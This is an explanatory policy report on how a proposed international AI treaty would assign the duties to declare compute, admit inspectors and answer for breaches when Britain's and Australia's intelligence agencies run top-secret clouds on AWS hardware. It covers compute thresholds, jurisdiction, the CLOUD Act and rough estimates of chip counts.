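# Allied intelligence agencies on American clouds: which state declares and answers for the AI under a treaty

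## What would an AI treaty ask states to declare, and why does a foreign-owned cloud make that hard?

Intelligence agencies in Britain and Australia have hired Amazon Web Services (AWS), an American company, to provide computing for their top-secret data and for the AI tools that work on it. Researchers have drafted AI treaties that would limit some kinds of AI development or use and require states to report the computing power behind them. No such treaty exists, but if governments concluded one, they would have to decide which state must report computers that one state's intelligence agencies use and another state's company supplies.

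A cloud is computing that a customer rents over a network. The provider buys the machines, houses them in data centres and maintains them, and the customer decides what to store and run on them. Very large providers, such as AWS, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. Most of their customers share buildings and hardware with one another. A top-secret cloud is a separate installation, with no connection to the public internet, for information at a government's highest ordinary classification.

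The important part for AI is the accelerator, a chip built for the enormous number of multiplications that AI models need. Most proposals measure computing power in these chips, with Nvidia's H100 as the unit, so a newer chip might count as several "H100-equivalents". A workload is any program that a customer runs on the machines. It may train a new model or use a finished one, for instance to translate or sort through documents.

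Britain and Australia belong, with the United States, Canada and New Zealand, to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing partnership that grew out of the Second World War. That history helps explain why they trust an American company with their secrets. It does little to settle which state should declare and answer for the AI, because a treaty would include other countries, most importantly China, that would have no reason to treat the five allies as a single state.

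### Chips, sites and training runs

A declaration is a state's formal report under a treaty of what it has, where it is and what it is used for. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that states first report where their AI chips are. Inspectors would count the chips, and cameras would confirm that they stay in place. Only after that would anyone check whether the chips are being used in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to hunting for secret data centres, partly because several data centres can work on one training run and a covert site may be hard to find. The chip supply chain is also narrow enough to monitor.

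The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation on the numbers inside a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, found that most of them set a limit in total training FLOP and regulate any AI that exceeds it. The limit is a proxy for danger, since models trained with more computing tend to be more capable. Because this is only an observed pattern, some researchers would add other measures. The approach dates back to at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* offered a draft moratorium with elements from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

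Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, went further and drafted a treaty article by article. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, so they propose strict limits. Their draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and any further training of an existing model above 10²³. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, a state must submit the training code, the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP before the run starts, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it. Runs below 10²² need no permission. The ban would affect developers immediately, because they had already exceeded the limit by 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

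The hardware threshold is 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Any larger cluster would have to be in a facility that the state has declared to a central technical body. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each state would submit a register of these clusters, listing the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

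Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the limit of sixteen H100s could complete a run of 10²² FLOP, the level at which reporting begins, in about a week. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which the ban begins, would take about two years. These times assume that each H100 calculates in a low-precision format and spends half its time on useful work, which gives about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip, or 1.6 × 10¹⁶ for sixteen.

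Three ordinary servers with eight H100s each, in one building, are enough to cross the hardware threshold. The duty also applies whatever the machines are used for, so an intelligence agency that only ran finished models and never trained one would still have its cluster registered. The cluster's use would then be monitored, and the methods that Scher and colleagues list include having its operator declare the workloads. In a top-secret cloud it is not obvious who the operator is, because the company keeps the machines running but may not know what the agency does with them.

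Other proposals set much higher thresholds. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals and found that four had numerical thresholds: the MIRI draft, a plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues for a global "pause button", *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. Miotti and Aguirre express cluster size in FLOP per second. The table converts their figures to H100s at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip, which is close to the H100's rated speed in the 16-bit format.

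| Proposal | Training run needs a licence or monitoring above | Training run banned above | Cluster needs a licence or monitoring above | Cluster banned above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 H100s | no limit |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | no figure | 10²⁵ FLOP | no figure | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | about 100 H100s | about 10,000 H100s |
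| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | about 1,000 H100s | about 100,000 H100s |

The chip threshold determines how much secret computing a treaty would cover. If it were 16 chips, almost any agency with serious AI tools would have something to declare. A threshold of 1,000 might exclude a modest secret cloud, in which case the question of which state must declare it would not arise.

### Three duties and three states

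An AI treaty would create at least three obligations, and they can fall on different states. The first is to declare the machines, and any large training run, in a report. The second is to let foreign inspectors into the buildings that house the machines. The third is to answer for a breach, which means bearing the legal and political consequences when someone has used the machines for something the treaty forbids.

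Suppose that Norway's intelligence service rents 5,000 H100s in Finland from an American company and uses them to train a model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The training would take about a week and would break the MIRI limit. Norway is the customer state, because its agency decides what runs on the machines. Finland is the host state, because the machines are there. The United States is the provider's home state, because the cloud company's parent is incorporated and headquartered there.

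Finland can send police to the building but may not know what the racks are computing. The American company has the serial numbers, and Washington has legal power over the company. Only Norway knows what the workload was. A complete declaration would therefore need facts from at least two of the three states, and Norway has a strong reason to keep its facts secret.

Public records do not supply the missing information. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research group, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Where the provider owns the machines in a secret cloud, this kind of tracing identifies the American company but not the country where the chips are or the agency that uses them.

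The MIRI draft shows how hard it is to word a treaty so that only one state must declare a cluster. It requires each party to declare the clusters within its "jurisdiction", but its article on definitions does not define that term. In law, jurisdiction is a state's power to make and enforce rules for people, companies or places, and several states can have it over the same thing. Finland has jurisdiction over the building because the building is in Finland, and the United States has jurisdiction over the company because the company is American. The easiest reading is territorial, which would require Finland to declare the cluster. But the opening article obliges each party to prevent forbidden development "within their borders and jurisdictions", which suggests that "jurisdictions" covers more than territory.

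Training runs fall under a different rule, which requires a party to report both its own runs and those of any entity within its jurisdiction. Norway's agency is part of the Norwegian state, so Norway would have to report the run even though Finland would have declared the chips under the territorial reading. If the treaty's executive council orders a surprise inspection, the draft clearly requires the country where the site is located to give access within 24 hours, so Finland would have to let inspectors into a site that holds Norwegian secrets.

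In their notes on forbidden research, Scher and colleagues imagine a company in one jurisdiction whose employee, in a second, operates chips in a third. They hold each state responsible for preventing its own part. This works reasonably well for a prohibition, because three states can all forbid the same thing, but less well for a register. All three states might list the same chips, though serial numbers could identify the duplicates, or each might leave it to the other two to list them.

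A breach would also have consequences for others besides the state that committed it. Scher and colleagues point out that putting chips in known places makes it easier for other parties to disable them if a state keeps violating the treaty. In the example, Norway is at fault, but the building is in Finland and the hardware may belong to American shareholders.

The British and Australian cases are simpler than this one because the customer state is also the host state, and only the company is foreign. The dispute between Norway and Finland therefore doesn't arise, but it is still unclear what obligations, if any, the United States has for machines that an American company supplies to an ally.

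The technical literature is little help on this question. Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal and sovereignty frictions out of their analysis, though they concede that these may become a constraint before the technical limits do.

### What governments have agreed so far

No agreement in force makes states declare AI computing power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) places the international proposals at the "conceptual or early negotiation stage" and says they depend on technical tools that are not yet good enough, such as on-chip metering. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for the treaty they proposed was missing.

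The binding rules on AI that governments have negotiated contain no such duty, and they make exceptions for national security work. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which Britain signed in September 2024, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its Article 3 lets a state exempt activities that protect its national security interests, provided they respect international law, and excludes national defence altogether. Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act similarly excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever type of entity carries out the work, so a private cloud company working for an intelligence agency can share the agency's exemption. The Act does not bind Britain or Australia as states, but treaty negotiators could use this clause as a model.

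President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models: internal monitoring, a team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a committee of the board. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Amazon, whose machines are at issue in both the British and the Australian case, did not sign.

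Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the message to the companies as an invitation to press ahead and police themselves. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, objected that the accord assigns no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. A declaration needs an authority to receive it, so the accord provides very little basis for treaty declarations.

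On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced, in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), that Britain would use its presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" between governments on AI in 2027. The compact would have four guardrails: people must be able to tell when an AI is going wrong and step in; developers must be open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI must serve good ends and stay out of the hands of bad actors. None of the four mentions chips, data centres or the declaration of computing power. The details may change, since Britain's AI Security Institute has yet to publish the standards it wants other countries to discuss.

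The compact is still the most likely place for Britain's position to take shape, because the government has put international agreement ahead of an AI law of its own (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). Chatham House argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) that the effort needs both the United States and China to take part.

A future treaty that copied the European exemptions would leave out secret clouds, so nobody would have to decide whether the customer, host or home state answers for them. Scher and colleagues instead insist that someone must verify what intelligence and military data centres do. They expect agencies and militaries to resist any monitoring, so they propose more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors. They admit that other parties might see this special treatment as unfair.

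A ban would surely have to cover classified computing, because a government that wanted to cheat would put the forbidden training run on whatever machines the treaty exempted, and a secret cloud would be the obvious place. But precedent suggests that states would exempt it, since both the convention and the Act have exceptions for national security. The question of which state must declare an ally's top-secret cloud arises only if negotiators include classified computing in the treaty.

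## What did Britain and Australia buy from Amazon?

Australia's government announced its top-secret cloud at a press conference in 2024 and gave a price and a starting date. Britain's government did not announce its contract, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times in 2021. For both countries, much of what a treaty register would need, such as the number of AI chips, is not public.

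### Britain

The Irish Times' *Amazon strikes deal with UK spy agencies to host top-secret material* is a reprint of an October 2021 Financial Times story. Four people familiar with the discussions told the Financial Times that Britain's spy agencies had signed a contract with AWS earlier that year. GCHQ, which intercepts communications, had pushed for the contract. MI5, the domestic security service, and MI6, the foreign intelligence service, would also use the cloud, as would other departments such as the Ministry of Defence during joint operations. Industry experts estimated the contract's value at £500 million to £1 billion over ten years, but the actual price could be very different.

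People with knowledge of the deal also said that all the data would stay in Britain and that Amazon would have no access to it. GCHQ refused to discuss its suppliers and AWS declined to comment, so neither party to the contract has confirmed either claim. A company without access to the data can still own the racks, replace failed chips and know exactly how many chips there are, and that count matters more for a declaration than the data does.

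The newspaper's sources expected the cloud to run speech recognition that could pick out and translate particular voices from hours of intercepted recordings. The three agencies would be able to search one another's databases faster. Officers overseas could share data more easily, so some of the use would happen outside Britain even if all the machines are in Britain. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, said the aim was to get more out of existing data, in minutes instead of weeks, rather than to collect more.

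GCHQ had first wanted a British provider, but two people familiar with the deal said no domestic company could offer the scale or the capabilities. AWS had worked for American intelligence since 2013, when the CIA signed a $600 million cloud contract with it on behalf of all the US agencies. Martin thought the risk was manageable as long as the company came from "a reliable country" and the agencies restricted its access to data. Gus Hosein of Privacy International, a campaign group, objected that the agencies had made the deal secretly and that Parliament, regulators and the public needed to know much more about it. According to Tech Monitor, the opposition's security spokesman wrote to the home secretary about the reports. Tech Monitor's own experts thought accidental exposure was a greater danger than foreign ownership and at least as likely with a British provider.

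The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) comes closest to official confirmation. The committee, made up of nine parliamentarians who see classified material, lists a move to a cloud platform among the major projects of each of the three agencies, MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. In the year to March 2023, MI5 was building its platform and transferring data to it, while GCHQ met five project milestones. MI6 hired commercial partners to help and chose the first five systems to move, but it had to reassess its requirements, and the delay cost an estimated £16.9 million. MI5's outline business case, which sets out a department's preferred option and the reasons for it, won approval only in May 2024.

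None of these entries names a supplier. AWS is the obvious candidate because the agencies were making the move in the years after the contract was reportedly signed, but this is an inference. If it is correct, MI5 at least was far from finishing the move three years after the contract. The committee also describes INDEX, a platform for sharing assessments between departments that will use machine learning to point analysts to relevant material, but does not connect it with any cloud company.

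According to the annual report, the account that funds the three agencies spent £4.87 billion in 2023–24. A contract worth £50 million to £100 million a year would be about 1% to 2% of that.

A much fuller official account exists, but it is not public. The committee opened an inquiry into cloud technologies in May 2021, five months before the press story. In *Intelligence and Security Committee*, a written statement to Parliament, the then prime minister Starmer (2026) disclosed that he had received the committee's closed report on 5 January and that the government had sent a closed response on 6 March, but he gave no findings. A treaty that made Britain register this cloud would therefore require it to give foreign governments facts that it has kept from most of its own Parliament.

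### Australia

On 4 July 2024 the Australian prime minister and defence minister announced a partnership between AWS and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's counterpart to GCHQ. The government would spend at least A$2 billion over ten years to establish and operate the cloud, according to Albanese and Marles in *Australian Government partners with Amazon Web Services to bolster national defence*. The cloud would hold top-secret data for Defence and the intelligence agencies and give them opportunities to use AI. The Office of National Intelligence, which sponsors the programme on behalf of the other nine intelligence agencies, presents faster sharing among the ten as a main purpose in *Australian Government Announces Top Secret Cloud* (2024).

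In the Australian Department of Defence's *Press Conference, Parliament House, Canberra* (2024), Richard Marles, the defence minister, said the cloud would be in place from 2027, with all its data held in purpose-built facilities at secret locations in Australia. The links between these facilities would carry only this data, which comes close to the "air gap" a reporter had asked about. The system spreads the data across a network of servers, so if one failed, others would carry on.

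Iain Rouse, who runs AWS's public sector business in Australia, said the purchase had two parts. AWS would design and build the infrastructure to the government's standards, and it would keep supplying software for the agencies to choose from. Australia has therefore bought a long-term relationship with AWS as well as data centres, and both the hardware and the software will change over the ten years. Under the strict draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, Australia would have to add each new batch of chips to its register.

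It is less clear who will own and run the machines. A local subsidiary of AWS will provide the service from three data centres, according to the trade press report *Covers come off Australia’s top secret cloud* (Wright, 2024). The Signals Directorate will write the standards and specifications. iTnews' *Australian government signs AWS to deliver $2bn top-secret cloud* describes the infrastructure as "built and run by AWS" and notes that the role of Australian subcontractors was unclear. Rachel Noble, then head of the Signals Directorate, told reporters that some top-secret data would stay in existing data centres that "remain exclusively the purview of the Commonwealth", meaning the federal government. This suggests that the new centres will not be exclusively the government's, though she didn't say who would own them.

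The people who work with the cloud will have to meet the standards Australia already applies to anyone with top-secret clearance. When a reporter asked about the US CLOUD Act, Noble also said the centres would run under Australian law.

The project has a larger military role than the word "intelligence" suggests. Marles's main example was a sensor on a defence platform that feeds data to a Joint Strike Fighter, which uses it to choose a target or protect a ship. He said the new cloud would manage all that data. An inspector counting AI chips would therefore be in a building that Australia's armed forces rely on in combat. The register in the strict draft treaty would also list the centres' addresses, which would be sensitive because, as one reporter pointed out, the centres would become targets in a war.

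Noble named two uses for AI. It would sort the data an agency collects, so that analysts see the important parts sooner, and it would help produce intelligence reports of the kind agencies have written for 80 years. Both uses involve models that are already trained, and no official mentioned training a large model from scratch.

Marles said that Australia "definitely" needed the cloud to share a common computing environment with American forces. Asked whether Washington had requested it, he said that the two countries worked on it together and that the Americans also wanted interoperability. The United States therefore has an interest in this cloud beyond being home to its supplier. But interoperability does not require either state to control the other's systems, and nothing Marles said indicated that the United States would have a say in what runs on the Australian machines.

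Australia's Office of National Intelligence invited expressions of interest in late 2020. Microsoft also competed but reportedly withdrew from later talks because it could not meet the requirements or the timetable, according to Wright. Breaking Defense's *$2 billion AUD deal for top secret Aussie cloud with AWS* presumes that AWS's existing work for American intelligence helped it win. The cloud is due to start in 2027, so as of December 2026 any figure for its computing power describes a system not yet due to be in service.

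### What a register would need

The table compares the two cases. "Not public" means the answer is not in the official statements or press accounts described above.

| | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Unnamed sources in the press; official progress notes that name no supplier | Ministers and officials, on the record |
| Location | In Britain, according to press sources; sites not public | In Australia, according to ministers; three sites, according to the trade press; addresses secret |
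| Owner of buildings and chips | Not public | Not public |
| Operator | AWS hosts the data, according to press sources; GCHQ's share of the work not public | AWS's local subsidiary, to standards set by the Signals Directorate |
| Staff | Not public | Must meet existing top-secret standards; nationality not public |
| Encryption keys | Not public | Not public |
| Software updates | Not public | AWS supplies new services and agencies choose among them; how the code gets into the closed system is not public |
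| AI uses named | Speech recognition and translation, according to press sources | Sorting collected data and helping to produce reports, according to officials |
| Number and type of AI chips | Not public | Not public |

Ownership of the hardware could decide which state has to declare it. Suppose a treaty required each state to register the chips that its companies own. If the Australian government owns the hardware, Australia declares it. If Amazon's Australian subsidiary owns it, the declaring state depends on whether the treaty assigns a subsidiary to the country where it is registered, which is Australia, or to the country where its parent has its headquarters, which is the United States. A rule based on territory avoids this problem, since all the chips are in Australia.

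After delivering the cloud, Amazon could still read the data if it holds the encryption keys, and could change how the machines behave if it writes the updates. Neither government has explained who does either, and they may well be right to keep this secret from foreign intelligence services. Treaty partners would still want to know before they accepted one state's word for what the machines were doing.

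### How much computing could the money buy?

No one has published the number of AI chips in either cloud, but the Australian price allows a rough estimate. Breaking Defense converted A$2 billion to US$1.3 billion, or US$130 million a year. If a fifth of one year's money, US$26 million, went on AI chips at an installed cost of US$40,000 each, it would buy 650. The one-fifth share is a guess and could easily be too high, because the cloud's main purpose is to store and share data, and the budget also has to cover buildings, ordinary servers, staff, electricity and software.

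Now assume that all 650 are H100s, that the agencies use them for a single training run of 90 days, and that the run achieves 40% of the chips' rated 16-bit speed. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds, so the total is:

650 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is twice the level at which the strict draft's ban begins and a fifth of the level at which Aguirre, like Miotti and colleagues, would begin oversight. The hardware would be about 40 times the strict draft's limit and well over Miotti and colleagues' limit, but under Aguirre's limit of 1,000 chips.

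Several of these assumptions could be wrong by a large factor, so the next table changes them one at a time. The second row uses the 2025 price from Scher and colleagues. The third uses a newer chip, Nvidia's B200, which does about 2.25 times as much 16-bit work as an H100. Nvidia does not publish list prices for such chips, so the installed cost of US$60,000 per chip in late 2026 is an assumption.

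| Case | Size in H100-equivalents | FLOP in a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of one year's money, US$40,000 per chip | 650 | 2.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Same money, about US$31,000 per chip | 830 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Same money, B200s at US$60,000 | 980 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Only 2% of one year's money, US$40,000 per chip | 65 | 2.0 × 10²³ |
| A fifth of each year's money for five years, all chips still running | 3,250 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
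| The original 650 split equally among three sites, one site used | 217 | 6.7 × 10²³ |

The amount of computing the agencies could buy depends heavily on the share of the budget they spend on it and how many years they keep buying, and only slightly on the price of a chip. With newer chips, one year's purchase could match the computing used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Five years of purchases could reach the 10²⁵ threshold used in two of the more permissive proposals.

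The last row depends on how fast the connections between sites are, because chips training together across several sites have to exchange results throughout the run. Marles mentioned dedicated links but not their speed. If they are too slow, the largest practical run is one that fits in a single building. In this example, that run falls below the strict draft's ban but still needs approval in advance.

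Australia's cloud would almost certainly meet the strict draft's hardware threshold and have to be in the register. Sixteen H100s at US$40,000 each cost US$640,000, which is half of one percent of a year's funding. It would be surprising if a ten-year programme that officials promote partly for its AI tools spent less than that on accelerators. To reach Aguirre's 1,000 chips in a single year, the programme would have to spend US$40 million, or 31% of that year's funding, which is possible but far from certain.

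The calculation for Britain is less certain because it relies on the press estimate of the price. At an assumed US$1.35 to the pound, £50 million to £100 million a year is US$68 million to US$135 million. The same fifth of annual spending would buy between 340 and 675 chips, and a 90-day run on them would use 1 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The agencies signed in 2021, before the H100 was on sale and before large language models were widely used, so the original contract may have included few accelerators, though the agencies could have added more since.

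The uses that officials and press sources have named would fall well short of the limits on training. The most likely kind of training in such a cloud is adapting an existing model to an agency's own documents. By a standard rule of thumb, this takes six operations per token (a word or piece of a word) of training text for each of the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens would therefore take about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below even the strict draft's reporting threshold of 10²². The 650 chips could complete that training in under five hours.

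Sorting documents also doesn't require anything like 650 chips unless the volume is enormous. Reading a token takes about two operations per parameter, so 650 H100s running the same 70-billion-parameter model at only a tenth of their rated speed could read some 30 billion words a day. Agencies that intercept communications do handle enormous volumes, and audio and video need far more computing than text, so this estimate doesn't rule out a large cluster. But it is a reason to treat the one-fifth assumption as generous.

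Other governments would care about what the chips could do as well as what the agencies say they are for. A cluster that sorts intercepted messages one month could start training a forbidden model the next, and 650 H100s would need only about six weeks to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Still, the secret cloud is small compared with Amazon's ordinary business in Australia. Albanese and Marles put the company's planned investment in Australian infrastructure at A$13.2 billion by 2027, more than six times the minimum that the secret cloud will cost over a decade. A treaty that exempted the secret cloud would still cover most of what Amazon builds in Australia, though outsiders would know least about the exempted part.

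### Japan's plan

Japan is preparing to do something similar. In August 2026 the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, described reports that the Japanese defence ministry would move classified information to a private cloud from American providers, starting in the fiscal year that begins in April 2027. Each branch of Japan's armed forces currently keeps such information on separate offline systems and has never put it on a commercial cloud. The cloud would add storage and computing power and let the ministry use AI to analyse growing volumes of data. By 4 September, *｢防衛機密をクラウド運用｣って大丈夫？* (伊藤, 2026), a Japanese security consultant's column on whether defence secrets are safe in a cloud, treated the move as already decided.

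Japan's provider may not be Amazon. In July, Oracle was ahead of Amazon, Microsoft and Google in the competition to build an air-gapped cloud for the Japanese government, according to a Financial Times story cited in *Oracle leads race to build Japan an air-gapped cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). The government had not decided and could still divide the work among several companies. It is unclear whether this is the same project as the defence ministry's.

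The United States has pressed Japan for years to strengthen its defences against Chinese hacking, and a secure cloud would let the United States and its allies send Japan sensitive material with less fear of leaks. Japan is outside the Five Eyes, so a treaty rule written only for those five countries would not cover it. If Japan does divide the work among several American companies, each could hold the serial numbers for part of one Japanese system, and only the Japanese government could compile the full list.

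## Can Washington or the company reach into an ally's secret cloud?

At the July 2024 press conference, a reporter asked whether Australia's new data centres would be subject to the US CLOUD Act, which lets American courts order cloud companies to hand over data stored abroad. Rachel Noble said they would not, that the matter was "handled separately", and that the centres would run under Australian law. Andrew Shearer, then head of the Office of National Intelligence, added "Fully sovereign", according to the Australian Department of Defence's transcript.

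The Lowy Institute treated Australia as the leader in "cloud sovereignty" when it asked how Japan would keep control of its secrets on American technology.

Noble was right that Australian law applies, because the machines will be in Australia, but that doesn't mean American law stops applying to Amazon. Neither official explained what "handled separately" meant. It could refer to a contract term, an understanding between the two governments, or a design that leaves Amazon with no readable data to hand over. Marles told the same reporters that the Commonwealth "and, indeed, Amazon Web Services Australia" would manage the data "at every point". That complicates the claim of full sovereignty, because American courts look closely at who manages data in practice.

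### Territory and nationality

International law lets a state regulate what happens on its territory or has substantial effects there, and what its nationals, including companies, do abroad. Australia has territorial jurisdiction over the data centres, and the United States has jurisdiction over Amazon by nationality. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a legal claim doesn't guarantee control. Control depends on whether the state can enforce its orders, whether the company cooperates, and what the governments have agreed.

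The two kinds of jurisdiction differ most in enforcement. A state may not send its officers to act in another country without that country's consent, so American marshals cannot simply enter a data centre in Australia. But an American court can fine Amazon in the United States until the company produces what the court ordered.

American courts used this method on banks long before cloud computing. In the early 1980s, a grand jury investigating drug trafficking subpoenaed the Miami branch of the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank, for records held at its branches in the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Antigua. The bank objected that foreign law forbade disclosure. A federal court held it in contempt, and an appeals court agreed that the American interest in the records was strong enough to justify enforcing the subpoena.

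### What the CLOUD Act compels

Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018 to settle a dispute over emails stored abroad. Investigators in a drugs case had a warrant for the contents of a Microsoft account, but Microsoft refused to hand over emails it had stored in Ireland. An appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016, though at least five federal courts elsewhere ruled the other way in similar cases. The Supreme Court was about to rule when Congress changed the statute, which made the case moot, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* recounts.

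The resulting provision, the U.S. Code's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records* (2018), requires a provider to preserve, back up or disclose the contents of communications and any record "pertaining to a customer or subscriber" within its "possession, custody, or control". This applies whether the information is inside or outside the United States.

To get the contents of an account, investigators need a warrant from an independent judge, who must find probable cause that a specific crime has occurred and that the account contains evidence of it. In *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019), the US Department of Justice stresses that the law does not permit bulk collection. The CLOUD Act is therefore a tool for criminal cases. Washington can order American providers to help collect foreign intelligence under a separate law,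 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which the reporter didn't ask about.

The CLOUD Act does not require Amazon to tell the US government how many AI chips it has in Australia. If a treaty made the United States compile a register from its companies' reports, Congress or the president would need another legal basis for requiring those reports. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closest to providing one. It told companies to report the location and total computing power of any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. That threshold is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, far more than the Australian cloud could plausibly contain. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

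A prosecutor with a criminal case could still get some of what a register would contain, because an invoice that lists accelerators is a record pertaining to a customer. In the Irish case, Microsoft argued that a court can make a bank produce a foreign branch's transaction records, but not the contents of a customer's safe deposit box there. The CLOUD Act overrode this argument for data that a provider controls, but the distinction is still useful. A count of chips resembles the bank's own records, while what an intelligence agency stores or trains resembles the contents of the box, so an inspector would get the count much more easily.

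It is also uncertain whether the Act covers a secret cloud. It binds providers of "electronic communication service", such as email, and of "remote computing service", which the statute defines as storage or processing offered "to the public". Amazon offers cloud services to the public, but it could argue that an installation built for ten intelligence agencies and the military is not offered to the public. The argument is weaker if the cloud also carries messages, since the definition of a communication service does not mention the public. Even if Amazon won, a grand jury could subpoena the company's own business records under the older rule from the bank case.

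### Possession, custody or control

The Act does not define its central test, "possession, custody, or control". In *Defining the Scope of “Possession, Custody, or Control”*, Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire (2020) studied how American courts had read the same words in the rules for civil and criminal procedure. They found that judges consider legal control, such as ownership of the company that has the data, and day-to-day control, meaning who handles the data in practice. Complete control of either kind is usually enough, and partial control of both can also be enough.

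Their examples suggest how a court might treat a secret cloud. An American company that runs human resources for a British one routinely handles the British company's data and probably controls it, although it owns none of it. If the contract only allows the American company to open a database, and it has never done so, a court is far less likely to find control. In 2019 a federal court in Alaska found that a contractor providing database services to the state government had possession and custody of the database. That precedent is a concern for a government that hires Amazon to host its files.

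If, however, the Australian agencies hold the encryption keys and Amazon's employees never see readable data, Amazon might possess scrambled copies but could not produce anything useful from them. The U.S. Department of Justice relies on a definition of control based on whether a company can "freely control production" of the data, and it confirms that the Act gives investigators no new power to compel decryption. This is probably the best defence of Noble's answer, but it depends on a technical arrangement that neither government has described.

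Amazon could also ask an American court to cancel an order that conflicts with foreign law. The Act created a special procedure for this when the foreign government has a data-access agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do. These agreements let each side's investigators send orders directly to the other's companies. Investigators can instead ask the other government for help, but successful requests take ten months on average, according to *United States and United Kingdom Sign the First Bilateral Agreement*. The agreement with Britain forbids either side from using it to target the other's government bodies. But the Justice Department maintains that American investigators can still use their ordinary powers outside the agreements, at the risk of a conflict of laws.

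Britain and Australia are poorly placed to object to the principle that a government can make companies produce data stored abroad, because both appear on the Justice Department's list of countries that claim this power.

### Does a local subsidiary change the answer?

A local subsidiary of AWS will provide the Australian service, and that company is probably Australian under international law. The leading case is *Barcelona Traction*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1970. The company in that case supplied electricity in Spain, was incorporated in Canada and had mostly Belgian shareholders. After a Spanish court declared it bankrupt, Belgium sued Spain on the shareholders' behalf. The judges held that Belgium had no right to bring the claim, because a company's nationality normally depends on where it is incorporated and has its registered office, whoever owns the shares.

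However, *Barcelona Traction* decided which state may bring a claim for a company. It did not prevent a state from giving orders to a parent company on its own territory, and American courts readily give such orders. Hemmings and colleagues conclude that a court would "almost certainly" find that an American parent controls the data of a wholly owned British subsidiary, because the parent can direct what the subsidiary does with the data. Majority ownership would probably be enough. By analogy with American banking law, they suggest that even a 25% stake might be enough, while a stake under 5% probably would not be.

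The Justice Department contends that the analysis is the same whatever the corporate structure, while others read the cases as treating structure as one factor among several. The dispute makes little difference if Amazon owns all of its Australian subsidiary, because both views then lead to the parent company.

Using a non-American provider would not necessarily put data out of Washington's reach. Inside Privacy (2019) explains that a European provider's subsidiary in the United States must obey CLOUD Act orders for any data it controls, including data held by a foreign parent. If GCHQ had found a British company large enough to host its cloud, that company might well have had an American business too.

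A host country's courts or government can order local companies to disregard American restrictions. In 1982 President Reagan barred the foreign subsidiaries of American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent, stopped a delivery to comply with the ban. A court in The Hague ordered it to deliver anyway, reasoning that the company was Dutch and that the United States had no good basis for controlling it. The British government ordered several companies in Britain to ignore the ban, and Reagan lifted it that November.

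An American order for details of a secret cloud would meet even stronger resistance. Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for a government contractor to disclose intelligence information if the disclosure is damaging, and Australian secrecy offences also cover contractors. The parent company could be fined in the United States for refusing the order, while its employees in Britain or Australia could be imprisoned for obeying it. A treaty could remove the conflict only if the customer state agreed to the disclosure, and a state that agreed might as well make the declaration itself.

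### Immunity of state property

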